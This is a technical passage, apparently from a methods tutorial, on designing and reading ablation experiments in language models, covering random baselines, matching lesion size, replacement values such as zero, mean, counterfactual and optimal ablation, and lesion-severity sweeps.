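Researchers with only a few draws usually report the mean and standard deviation of the random deficits instead, so readers can see how many standard deviations separate the target from the mean. That works if random deficits roughly follow a bell curve, but often they don't. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, a few random sets happened to contain neurons on which much of the network depended. The spread kept growing as the number of draws increased, so it never became stable enough to use for comparison.

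An experiment in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows how badly a few random draws can mislead. The main model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has six layers that use standard attention and 18 that use linear attention, a substitute that needs less computation. The measure of damage was perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token, which rises as its predictions get worse. Removing the six standard-attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to an average of 41,154 over five trials, with a standard deviation of 81,609.

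Four of the five random trials had an average perplexity of 350, and removing the attention layers did more damage than that. The fifth trial happened to remove layer 0, and its perplexity reached 204,370. With that trial included, removing the attention layers appears 66 times less damaging than removing random layers.

A random choice of six layers out of 24 includes layer 0 a quarter of the time. A team that ran five trials would therefore never draw layer 0 about 24% of the time and would reach the opposite conclusion. Averaging the loss instead of its exponential, perplexity, would have made the result less fragile. The average loss over the five trials corresponds to a perplexity of at most about 1,250, which is twice the target's 625 rather than 66 times. Borobia and colleagues advise caution because of the variance.

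Accuracy could not distinguish the two lesions because both reduced it to floor level. The intact model averaged 0.476 across five benchmarks, compared with 0.210 without the attention layers and 0.206 without six random layers.

More test examples cannot make up for too few random sets. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) ablated two groups of units in a recurrent language model, which reads text one word at a time and carries information forward. One group was 9 "controller" units, which have strong connections to one another, and the other was 10 "integrator" units, which retain earlier context for longest. They compared each group with an equal number of random units from the same 650-unit layer. Over all words, ablating the controllers did more damage than ablating random units, and ablating the integrators did less. This order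 reversed on the last word of each sentence.

The p-values for these differences, which range from 0.017 to below 0.001, come from 100 batches of text. They are good evidence that the same units would behave the same way on other text, but little evidence of what another ten random units would have done, since one influential unit in the random set would affect all 100 batches. Such a unit could also explain why integrators seemed less important than random units overall.

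An easy improvement is to draw a new random set for every test question, as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does with 12 neurons at a time. The average then covers many sets, so no single unlucky draw can dominate it. But the average does not show how often one fixed random set would do as much damage as the target.

Evidence can also accumulate over tasks. The main claim in *Calibrated concept profiles* rests on a sign test, which counts how many of the 16 target sets do more damage than the average of 20 random sets. If each target set had an even chance of doing so, the probability that all 16 would is 1 in 65,536. The long tail makes this test stricter than it looks, because a few very damaging random sets raise the average above the damage a typical random set does. The test's main weakness is that it assumes the target sets are independent, so an influential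 neuron that appears in several of them would be counted several times.

### What "same size" can mean

So far the random sets have matched the target only in the number of units. What an ablation does to a layer depends on more than that. Each neuron i in an MLP block has an activation aᵢ and adds aᵢwᵢ to the block's output, where wᵢ is the list of its outgoing weights. If the researcher replaces aᵢ with rᵢ for every neuron in a set S, the output changes by

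Δ = Σ (rᵢ − aᵢ)wᵢ, summed over the neurons in S

Matching the unit count equalizes only the number of terms in this sum. Under zero ablation, where rᵢ is 0, a neuron whose activation is near zero on the task's inputs contributes almost nothing, while a neuron with a large activation and large outgoing weights contributes a lot.

Unit count is an even worse measure of lesion size when the units are of different kinds. In GPT-2 small, an attention head has about 0.2 million weights and an MLP block about 4.7 million, so five MLP blocks contain 24 times as many parameters as five heads. Matching the number of parameters removes that difference, but it doesn't account for how often the model uses those parameters on the task.

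Researchers can also match component type, as Li and Subramani did with random sets of the same size and composition as their targets. This is impossible when the target set contains every unit of its type. Borobia and colleagues removed all six of their model's attention layers, so their random sets mixed attention and linear layers. Their lesion of all 18 linear layers was even harder to control, because any 18 of the model's 24 layers must include at least 12 of the target layers, so the baseline largely repeats the lesion.

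Activation magnitude matters because selection methods often favour strongly active neurons. When *Calibrated concept profiles* switched to a selection rule that excluded neurons whose activations were large only because of their position, the deficits shrank at every stage of training. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* includes a control for this problem, consisting of neurons with high activations but a low estimated effect on the answer. If ablating them does little, high activation alone does not explain the damage from ablating the target neurons. But these neurons are too easy to beat as a baseline, because they were chosen partly for their low estimated effect.

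Random directions have a similar problem. If a model represents each token with 768 numbers, a random direction captures on average 1/768, or 0.13%, of the variation in its activations. A direction that encodes something useful will usually capture more, so deleting it removes more activity than deleting a random direction from the same layer, whatever information it encodes.

The length of Δ would be a better measure of size than any of these, since it combines the number of neurons, how far each one moves and how strongly each affects the output. Lesions matched on it could still differ in other ways. Borobia and colleagues measured how much each layer changes the activations that pass through it, relative to their original size. Layer 0 scored 1.98, while the other linear layers averaged 0.50 and the attention layers 0.59. Removing layers with higher scores tended to reduce accuracy more,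 with a correlation of 0.547, but in a second model, Falcon-H1-0.5B, the correlation was only 0.265. Activation change thus accounts for about 30% of the variation in damage in one model and 7% in the other, so two lesions with the same score can still do very different amounts of damage for reasons unrelated to the task.

### Random heads from the same layer

Because layer 0 is such an extreme case, many researchers draw their random units from the same layers as the target units. Xu did this for sets of five attention heads, first with one random draw and then with ten. The table gives deficits in percentage points for two of the tasks, continuing sequences and choosing the right name. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

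| Model and task | Target heads | One random draw | Ten random draws (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, sequences | 80.5 | 40.7 | 57.5 ± 18.1 |
| Pythia, sequences | 38.1 | 3.4 | 21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMoE, sequences | 1.7 | 43 | 21.3 ± 31.7 |
| OLMo, names | 32 | −5 | 6.6 ± 9.3 |
| OLMoE, names | 18 | 0.6 | 0.5 ± 5.1 |

With one random draw, ablating Pythia's target heads did 11 times as much damage on sequences as ablating random heads. With ten draws the ratio fell to 1.8, and one of the ten random sets lowered accuracy by 73 points, almost twice as much as the target heads did. The p-value is therefore at least 2/11, or 0.18. For names in OLMo, ablating the single random draw improved accuracy by 5 points, so Xu first reported an infinite ratio, which fell to 4.8 with ten draws.

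All five of OLMo's target heads for sequences are in layer 0, the first layer to process the input, and removing any five heads from that layer is destructive. The target lesion cut accuracy from 80.5% to zero, the largest possible drop, so the 23-point gap between target and random heads might have been wider on a measure that could fall further. Xu concludes that same-layer random heads make a poor baseline when the targets are concentrated in layer 0. Another reading is that the baseline was useful because it showed that most of the damage came from losing five heads in layer 0, and that the evidence for these five in particular is weak.

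Excluding the targets also matters here. OLMo's layer 0 has 16 heads, like the imaginary layer above, so excluding the five targets leaves 11 to draw from. Those 11 heads yield only 462 different sets of five, compared with 4,368 for all 16. With so few sets, a researcher could ablate every one instead of drawing at random.

The same kind of control works much better away from layer 0. Ablating Pythia's five heads for completing date ranges, which are spread over layers 4 to 11, produced a 69-point deficit that no random set came near. Ten random draws cannot give a p-value below 0.09, but the evidence is stronger than that p-value alone would indicate, because the gap is so wide and the random sets showed no visible variation.

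If a task depends on one layer more than others, a same-layer baseline subtracts that dependence from the result. Huang reports both a whole-model baseline and a same-layer baseline, which avoids having to choose between them. An effect that exceeds the whole-model baseline but not the same-layer one is evidence that the layer matters and that the particular heads may not.

### Matching how far activations move

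Some selection methods almost guarantee that the target lesion will be larger than a random one with the same number of units. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons whose activations in one language barely overlap with their activations in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, it selects 2,972 of about 458,000 neurons, divided among seven languages. To ablate the French neurons, for example, the researchers replace each one's activation with its average over the other six languages. They chose these neurons because their activations in French differ so much from those in the other languages, so the replacement changes their activations a lot, while it would barely change those of most other neurons.

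The researchers therefore matched the displacement, the distance between a neuron's average activation in the target language and the value that replaced it. They drew random neurons from outside the selected sets, with the same number in each layer, and moved each by the same number of its own standard deviations as the target neurons (1.6 to 2.2, depending on the language). They repeated the draw three times.

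Ablating the selected neurons raised the model's loss on their own language by 1.198 nats on average. Displacing random neurons by the same amount raised it by 0.013 nats, about 1% as much. Halving the displacement of the random neurons lowered that increase to 0.006 nats. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the increases were 1.395 nats for selected neurons and 0.010 nats for random ones.

Three draws could easily miss a rare neuron that the whole model depends on. But the result held for every language and in both models, so it is unlikely to be due to a lucky draw. A more serious limitation is that the control matches standard deviations, not raw distances. If a random neuron's activations normally vary a tenth as much as a target neuron's, moving both by two standard deviations changes the random neuron's activation by a tenth as much. The random neuron may also have smaller outgoing weights.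 For both reasons, the lengths of Δ in the formula may still differ.

Another experiment in the same study makes this less worrying. The researchers selected the same total number of neurons by the raw distance between their activations in different languages, which favours neurons with large swings. The deficit fell from 1.20 nats to 0.62, when it should have risen if raw displacement were causing the damage.

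The results for Chinese show that a large ratio can accompany a small effect. Ablating the selected neurons raised the loss 15 times as much as ablating random ones, but the increase was only 0.009 nats, which lowers the probability of a typical token by less than 1%. Only 27 neurons qualified as specific to Chinese. Most of the neurons that distinguished Chinese from other languages also distinguished Japanese from them, and ablating that shared set raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

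### Least-active and least-selective units

Some studies compare their target units with the units at the other end of the ranking instead of with random ones. *On Emergent Social World Models*, for example, uses the least active units. This is a much weaker test because zeroing a unit whose activation is already close to zero leaves the network almost unchanged, so the control deficit will be small regardless of the task or what the target units do. Ablating the target set could cause a larger deficit than this control and still do no more damage than ablating an average random set.

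The least selective units are those that respond most similarly to the two kinds of input used for selection, such as sentences and lists of invented words. They can include neurons that are strongly active on every input, and every task may depend on these. Ablating a baseline made of such neurons can be very damaging, so even important target units may fail to beat it. If the unselective units are instead mostly inactive, the baseline will be as easy to beat as one made of the least active units. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the units' activations.

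A given ranking also has only one set of the hundred least active or least selective units. Ablating that set produces a single deficit instead of the distribution needed for a p-value like the one in step 5. These units are useful for checking that the ablation code does not itself break the network, but random sets matched on activation are better for judging whether a deficit is unusual.

### Important units can serve several tasks

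Even when the target units clearly beat a well-matched baseline, the gap may change with the details of the ablation. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study of grammar, removing the selected 1% of units reduced accuracy by 7.61%, against 1.68% for a random 1%, but the random figure, an average over four draws, varied greatly with those details. With 0.5% of units, the selected and random deficits were 5.34% and 0.97%. With 5% of units, they were 15.17% and 12.72%, so removing random units would have caused most of the damage.

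Changing the replacement value had a similar effect. When the researchers set the ablated 1% of units to a common average activation instead of zero, ablating the selected units reduced performance by 7.88%, about as much as before, but ablating random units reduced it by 5.82%. A baseline measured at one lesion size or replacement value therefore can't be used to judge an ablation at another.

When Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the selection on separate halves of the data, between 63% and 95% of the units were the same, depending on the point of grammar. Two random 1% sets would share only about 1%, so the selected units were not a product of noise. But different points of grammar often shared units too. The sets for the benchmark's several tests of agreement between determiners and nouns ("these books", not "these book") had 69% of units in common on average. Those for subject-verb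 agreement shared 40%. The overlap between different kinds of agreement was 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other grammar.

Some of this overlap may not be due to grammar. To check, the researchers selected units that responded when a noun or verb was swapped for an unrelated one, leaving the grammar intact. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only slightly less than some kinds of agreement overlapped with each other.

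The two most similar tests, both of number agreement between a determiner and its noun, shared 86% of their units, so ablating either set removes most of the other. Both sets could easily beat a random baseline, but a dissociation between them would be surprising. The study doesn't show whether there is one, because the researchers measured each ablation only on the point of grammar for which they had selected the units. In the worked example's table, their results would fill the diagonal and the bottom row, but not the cells that show how ablating one task's units affects performance on another task.

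Low overlap between two sets of units also would not show that each set contributes to only one task. One pair of tests, on agreement in the presence of a distracting noun and on a rule for forming questions, shared only 0.05% of their units. Both sets could still contribute to both tasks, and only ablating each set and testing both tasks would show whether they do.

In the language-neuron study, ablating a language's neurons raised the loss by 1.198 nats on that language and by 0.006 on the others, while ablating the displaced random neurons raised it by 0.013 on both. The comparison with random neurons shows that the selected neurons are important, and the near-zero damage to the other languages is evidence that they are specific to that language.

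## Zero, mean, resample and other replacement values

In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' grammar study, ablating random units by setting them to a common average did much more damage than setting them to zero. These are two of several values that researchers use to replace activations, and each amounts to a different lesion.

### Five replacement values

Let a(x) be a unit's activation on input x, and let r be the value that replaces it.

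| Method | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | r = 0 | How well does the network perform if the unit outputs nothing? |
| Mean ablation | r = E[a(X)] | How well does it perform if the unit stays at its average level on every input? |
| Resample ablation | r = a(x′), for a random input x′ | How well does it perform if the unit responds to an unrelated input? |
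| Counterfactual ablation | r = a(x̃), for the input x̃ paired with x | Does the unit carry the information that differs between the two inputs? |
| Optimal ablation | r = the constant c with the lowest E[loss(X, c)] | How well could it perform if the unit carried no information about the input? |

E[·] stands for an average over a reference dataset, and loss(X, c) measures how much the network's predictions on X change when the unit's activation is set to c. Li and Janson (2024) introduced the last method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish *total* ablation, where the replacement value is independent of the current input, from *partial* ablation, where it depends on that input. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the paired input usually shares most of its words with the original. In one of their tasks, a model continues "The conflict began in 1889 and ended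 in 18" with a number above 89. The paired prompt differs only in replacing 1889 with 1801, which makes nearly every ending valid. Another partial method adds random noise to the activation, which degrades the information without deleting it.

Papers use "resample" in two senses. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses it for the activation on a randomly drawn image, as in the table. Li and Subramani use it for the activation on a paired, corrupted input, which is counterfactual ablation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, also ties the term to counterfactual inputs. Two papers that report "resample ablation" may therefore describe very different lesions.

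### How far each method moves a unit

Suppose a unit's activation has mean m and variance v. If a researcher replaces it with a constant c, the expected squared change is

E[(c − a)²] = v + (m − c)²

Zero ablation replaces an activation with 0, which gives a mean squared change of v + m², where m is the activation's mean and v is its variance. Mean ablation replaces it with m, which gives v, the smallest value any constant can achieve. Under resample ablation, the old and new activations have the same mean and vary independently, so their variances add up to a mean squared change of 2v.

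Suppose a unit's activation is 2 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 4 when it is plural, and both are equally common. Its mean m is then 3 and its variance v is 1, so the expected squared change is 10 under zero ablation, 1 under mean ablation and 2 under resample ablation. By this measure, zero ablation makes a lesion ten times as large as mean ablation does, although a paper would report "one unit" in both cases.

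Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, searched GPT-2 small for connections between components whose removal would make the model produce less toxic text. The search using zero ablation selected 12 of the 11,611 connections, while the one using mean ablation selected 84 for a similar effect. The two searches weighted toxicity slightly differently, so the replacement value may not explain the whole sevenfold difference.

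The mean also depends on the reference dataset, so the choice of dataset can create or remove a dissociation. For example, a unit might have an activation of 3 on every arithmetic problem and 0 on every grammar question.

| Replacement value | Change on arithmetic | Change on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 0 |
| Mean over the task being tested | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over both tasks | 1.5 | 1.5 |

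Zero ablation can harm only arithmetic here, while replacing activations with the task's own mean can harm neither task and replacing them with the pooled mean can harm both. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains that zero ablation removes both the part of an activation that is the same across prompts and the part that varies with the prompt, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. If the network does arithmetic only when a constant signal marks the prompt as arithmetic, a mean over arithmetic prompts will leave that signal in place and miss the unit that carries it.

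### Why the size of the change does not determine the harm

Suppose a later layer treats the subject as plural whenever the singular-plural unit exceeds 3.5, and nothing else in the network carries this information.

| Replacement value | Expected squared change | Accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 50% |
| Mean | 1 | 50% |
| Resample | 2 | 50% |
| Counterfactual | 4 | 0% |

Zero and the mean are both below 3.5, so the network classifies every subject as singular and is right half the time. A resampled value is right half the time by chance. Counterfactual ablation always substitutes the value for the opposite grammatical number, so the network is always wrong, even though this changes the value less than half as much as zero ablation does.

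Small changes can be analysed without a threshold. Let g(x) be the rate at which the network's score rises as the unit's activation rises. To a first approximation, replacing the activation with a constant c causes a deficit of

(m − c) · E[g] + Cov(a, g)

The first term depends on how far the constant is from the unit's mean. The covariance term is large when the unit tends to be active on the inputs where more activation helps. Mean ablation eliminates the first term, while zero ablation keeps both, and the two can have opposite signs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) estimated such terms for features found in four language models by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into simpler parts. Under zero ablation, the covariance term was larger for 52% of the estimates in GPT-2, 34% and 39% in two Gemma models, and 17% in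 Llama-3.1-8B. So the average activation alone would be a poor guide to the harm in any of these models.

Kousar and Zia controlled for lesion size in image classifiers. They mean-ablated one block at a time, then compared this with a change of exactly the same size in the same place, shuffled among the block's channels so that it no longer matched what the block computed. In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, the direction of the change mattered, and the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled one. In MambaVision-T, which combines attention with another kind of layer, the two did almost equal harm, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 points. Location mattered in this model, as changes of equal size did several times as much damage at the attention blocks as at the others. However, removing any single block of MambaVision-T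 lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, so an effect of direction would have been hard to detect.

Displacement matching, which the language-neuron study used for its random baseline, therefore controls for one property of a lesion and leaves at least two others uncontrolled.

### Objections to each value, and the case for it

Li and Janson divide the harm from an ablation into *deletion*, the loss of information the component carried, and *spoofing*, the insertion of misleading information. In their example, a classifier relies on one component to choose between two labels. Without that component's information, the best response is to give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69 nats, which measures the component's contribution. If a researcher instead inserts the component's activation from an input with the other label, the classifier becomes certain of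 the wrong label, and the resulting infinite loss overstates that contribution.

Zero is the value most open to criticism for spoofing. If a unit normally ranges from 2 to 4, zero is outside the range the later layers received during training, so they did not learn to treat it as "no information". The usual defence of zero is based on the transformer's architecture, in which each head and MLP block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, note that zeroing such an output is the same as deleting the component, while mean ablation is the same as replacing it with a constant. Zero is therefore the right choice for an engineer who wants to know what can be deleted, but it can still disrupt the later layers, which learned to work with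 the component present.

Zero is a natural replacement value in some networks. Dropout sets random activations to zero at each training step, so the later layers of a network trained with it learn to work with zeros, and a zero then carries no false information. Li and Janson note that although dropout makes the deficits more accurate, it also leads the network to spread each computation over many units, which makes the network harder to divide into parts. Zero is also natural for a neuron that is inactive on most inputs, and for any unit whose mean is close to zero. It needs no reference dataset, which matters for open-ended tasks where prompts differ in length and content.

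A mean may match no real activation. The singular-plural unit is never at 3, and a later layer could respond to 3 in a way that it responds to neither 2 nor 4. The advantage of the mean is that it minimises the squared error in the activation among constants. If everything after the unit is linear, it also minimises the squared error in the output, as Li and Janson show, but language models are far from linear, which weakens this guarantee. Researchers often compute a separate mean for each word position, and if only the longest prompt in the dataset reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the late positions.

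Resample ablation avoids the objection to both constants because it uses a value that the unit actually produces. But that value comes from another input and may be inconsistent with everything else in the network, to a degree that varies by task. When Li and Janson drew random prompts for the task with years, which has one sentence template, the replacement values came from nearly identical sentences and the damage was relatively low. A task about names used several templates, so a value computed at one word was often inserted at an unrelated word, and the damage was relatively high. Resampling can therefore be a harsher lesion on one task than on another simply because the prompts are more varied, which is a serious problem if the study claims a dissociation between those two tasks.

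Counterfactual ablation reduces such conflicts by changing only a few words, and Mueller and colleagues favour it partly because it sets components only to values they would actually take. It suits narrow questions about one piece of information. Its weakness is that the choice of pair largely defines the task. Accuracy can fall below chance if the paired input has a definite rival answer, because the ablation pushes the network towards that answer, but it should fall only to chance if the paired input is neutral. A researcher who uses the first kind of pair for task A and the second kind for task B could find a larger deficit on A for that reason alone. Some tasks have no good pairs. "Paris is not a city in the country of" has one more word than "Paris is a city in the country of", so every activation after the extra word is shifted by one position.

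Replacing activations with real ones can still push the network as a whole outside its normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which the natural states fill a circle. With a radius of 1, the points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both lie inside. Copying the second point's second coordinate into the first point gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, about 1.27 from the centre, even though each coordinate is within its normal range.

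Li and Janson go further and argue that "off-distribution" is the wrong criticism of replacement values for internal units. A neuron's activation can usually be predicted from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any change to it creates a combination that the network never produces. Many of those combinations don't affect later layers, while a normal combination can still mislead them if it belongs to a different input. This seems right, but researchers mostly can't measure whether a replacement misleads later layers, whereas they can measure its distance from normal activations. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a related dispute about replaced activations that change behaviour through normally dormant pathways. Researchers have shown that this can happen but disagree about how often it does.

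### Optimal ablation

Optimal ablation replaces a unit's activation with a constant chosen to change the network's predictions as little as possible. Li and Janson start from the unit's mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed. They minimise the KL divergence between the ablated and intact networks' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

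No total ablation can give a lower average loss than replacing the component with the best constant, as measured on the data used to choose that constant. Let L(c) be the average loss when the constant is c, and let c* be the constant with the lowest loss. Zero ablation has loss L(0) and mean ablation has loss L(m), and neither can be lower than L(c*). Resample ablation draws its value independently of the current input, so its expected loss is an average of L(c) over many values of c, which also can't be lower than L(c*). The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement value depends on the input. It also doesn't cover accuracy, new data, or a search that stops before it reaches the minimum.

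A larger change to a unit can therefore do less harm. The mean is the constant that moves a unit least, so replacing the unit with c* moves it at least as far, but the loss is never higher than with the mean.

Li and Janson compared six replacement values by ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time. The task, as in Xu's study, was to supply the right name to continue a sentence about two people. For counterfactual ablation, the paired prompt contained different names.

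| Replacement value | Average deficit (KL divergence) | Optimal deficit as a share of this one (median unit) | Rank correlation with counterfactual deficits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

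For the median unit, about two-thirds of the mean-ablation deficit and nearly nine-tenths of the zero-ablation deficit could have been avoided without giving the network any information about the input. Li and Janson attribute all of this avoidable part to spoofing. The counterfactual and optimal deficits were close for the median unit, but their means were far apart (0.0296 and 0.0035, respectively), so a minority of units must account for most of that gap.

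Optimal ablation kept its advantage when many connections were ablated at once. Li and Janson searched for the set of about 1,000 of GPT-2's 32,491 connections that best preserved the model's predictions on the names task when the rest were ablated. The best loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation.

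Li and Janson acknowledge that an optimised constant may make the deficit understate a unit's role by activating a mechanism that the network did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping such redundant mechanisms would waste capacity. Some units may also have no neutral value, in which case even the best constant is misleading.

Optimal constants complicate tests for dissociations because the best constant depends on the task. If researchers fit one constant for task A and another for task B, they lesion the same unit in two different ways. Comparing the deficits is still reasonable, since each is the smallest possible for its task. Fitting a single constant to both tasks keeps the lesion the same, but each deficit may no longer be the smallest possible.

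### Whether rankings and selectivity change

Changing the replacement value can affect a dissociation because it doesn't scale every unit's deficit by the same factor. The last column of the table shows a rank correlation of only 0.590 between zero-ablation and counterfactual deficits, so a researcher who selects the top five heads by one method may well get a different five by the other.

Agreement between zero and mean ablation is informative only when the two replacement values differ. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the deficits from the two methods across 67 points of grammar in seven models. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five of the models, but their average activation was about 0.0001 or smaller, so mean ablation was nearly the same as zero ablation. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero.

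Gemma and GPT-2 probably also explain why the random baseline rose so much. The average random deficit rose by 4.14 points across seven models, or 29 points in total, and almost none of that can have come from the five models where the replacement value barely changed. By the same reasoning, mean ablation of the selected units produced a total deficit of about 27 points in the two models, and mean ablation of random units produced one of at least 29. The selected units' advantage would then have disappeared in these two models combined, although it remains in the average over all seven.

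The result may be due to the mean that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used, a single average over all units in all layers, which they wrote into every ablated unit. If a unit's activation has mean −3 and variance v, and the common average is 1, the expected squared change is v + 16, compared with v + 9 under zero ablation and v under ablation to the unit's own mean. This lesion is harsher than either standard method, and it mostly tests how the network responds to a value that is unusual for the unit.

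*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check on weights instead of activations. In Gemma-3-1B, replacing weights with their overall mean disrupted the model's predictions about as much as replacing them with zero, with a median difference of about 2%. The language errors that followed attention damage also still differed from those that followed MLP damage in largely the same way. Again, the means were tiny compared with the weights they replaced. Means taken over single rows or columns of the weight matrices gave noisier results.

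*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that selectivity can persist after the switch. It took five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that had been selected for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ablated them both ways.

| Replacement value | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6% ± 6.8 | −60.2% ± 4.3 | −1.0% ± 0.8 |
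| Mean | −36.3% ± 5.9 | −55.4% ± 9.4 | −1.0% ± 0.5 |

Mean ablation reduced mathematics performance less than zero ablation did, by under one standard deviation, and preserved performance on the general tasks equally well. Spoofing by zeros therefore cannot be the main reason for this dissociation. Ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K scores by about 6% and scores on six other benchmarks by less than 3% each, and left arithmetic almost unchanged.

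*Thinking Sparks!* reports the opposite result. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the study mean-ablated five "reasoning" heads and, separately, five heads that mattered in the model before reasoning training. Both lesions lowered the score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50, so the two groups looked equally important. The study then used zero ablation for its main experiments, partly because mean ablation distinguished so weakly between groups of heads. It also argues, reasonably, that prompts in open-ended mathematics are too varied to supply a meaningful mean, and it claims only that the heads are necessary under complete removal. Still, choosing a replacement value because it separates the groups makes the separation weaker evidence. The groups may differ mainly in their constant output, which mean ablation leaves in place.

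In other comparisons, the choice of replacement value changed some details but not the broad conclusions. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. It overwrote one reasoning step at a time with zero, the mean over all steps, the mean for that step, or one of three noisy values, and reached the same conclusions each time. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting language models to low-resource languages, found that zero ablation was harsher than mean ablation and gave more variable results, but the overall pattern was the same. When it zeroed every attention head outside a comparison group in one model, the model kept 70% of its accuracy, yet zeroing the comparison group itself reduced accuracy by only 6%. One possible explanation, according to the paper, is that zeroing most of the heads also removes some that interfere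 with the task.

Units can also score better when the test uses the same replacement value that was used to select them. Mueller and colleagues used one search method with three replacement values to find the connections that GPT-2 needs for the names task, then tested each set of connections with counterfactual ablation. The set found with counterfactual values had an error of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for mean values, 0.30 for optimal values and 0.75 for random sets. They expected this result because the search and the test used the same kind of ablation. They also tried the methods on a small network trained to use a known set of connections, where a perfect search would score 1. There, counterfactual values lost their advantage, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.78 for mean values and 0.77 for optimal values. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) similarly reports that several search methods did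 well under counterfactual ablation but much less well under zero ablation.

If a study selects its target units by zeroing them one at a time, zeroing them again should reduce performance more than zeroing random units. Mean ablation is a harder test for the same units.

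## Varying lesion severity

In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), the American psychologist Karl Lashley described testing white rats on mazes of three levels of difficulty after six degrees of damage to their cortex. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, the location of the damage generally made little difference, but larger lesions did more harm on every maze, and the effect of lesion size was much stronger on difficult mazes than on easy ones.

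Lashley concluded that the memory of a maze is spread over the whole cortex. He used *equipotentiality* to mean that any intact part can take over from a lost one, and *mass action* to mean that performance falls in proportion to the amount of damage. Some later psychologists explained the same results without equipotentiality. A rat finds its way by touch, smell, hearing and sight, so running a maze may depend on many small, localized connections in different places, and a larger lesion destroys more of them. Alternatively, the brain may store each memory several times.

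Lashley's 1930 figures, the ones that worried Teuber, show why several lesion sizes are needed. The limit on cortical loss was 15% for the complex maze and 50% for the simple one. A rat that has lost 10% of its cortex should manage both mazes, and one that has lost 60% may well fail both. An experimenter who tested a single lesion size would find a dissociation only if that size fell between the two limits.

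### How to run a severity sweep

A *severity sweep* repeats an ablation at several sizes or strengths and plots the deficit at each. Researchers can vary the fraction of units they remove, the number of layers they damage, the factor by which they shrink the weights, the strength of added noise, or the threshold for selecting target units.

Target sets should be nested, so that the top 2% of the ranking contains the top 1%. If each step used different units, a bump in the curve might come from which units were lesioned instead of how many. Partial random lesions should be drawn several times at every level. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, trained 20 copies of one network and damaged each copy ten times at each of 21 levels. Finding a useful range of levels also takes some searching. When they multiplied the weights by a constant,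 they had to keep it between 0.55 and 0.75, because values outside that range left performance at the ceiling or the floor.

Lesioning the same percentage of two components can remove very different numbers of weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one type of matrix at a time. In the first 13 layers of Gemma-3-1B, the key matrices, which help determine the positions each attention head attends to, have 3.8 million weights in total, while the gate matrices in the MLP blocks have 103.5 million. A 100% lesion of the gates therefore removes 27 times as many weights as a 100% lesion of the keys.

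### Reading the curves

If the deficits on two tasks rise in parallel as lesion severity increases, there is no evidence that the lesion's effect is becoming more selective. If the deficits diverge, as they did for Lashley's easy and difficult mazes, the target units may serve one task more than the other, or one task may be more fragile. Testing both tasks under random lesions helps to distinguish these explanations, because a difference in fragility should make the deficits diverge there too.

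Two tasks' curves can also cross as the lesion grows, as they did in the example with one pool of units. A crossing of this kind is therefore not evidence of separate parts. Once both curves have fallen to chance, each deficit is the difference between the intact score and chance, whichever units the researcher removed.

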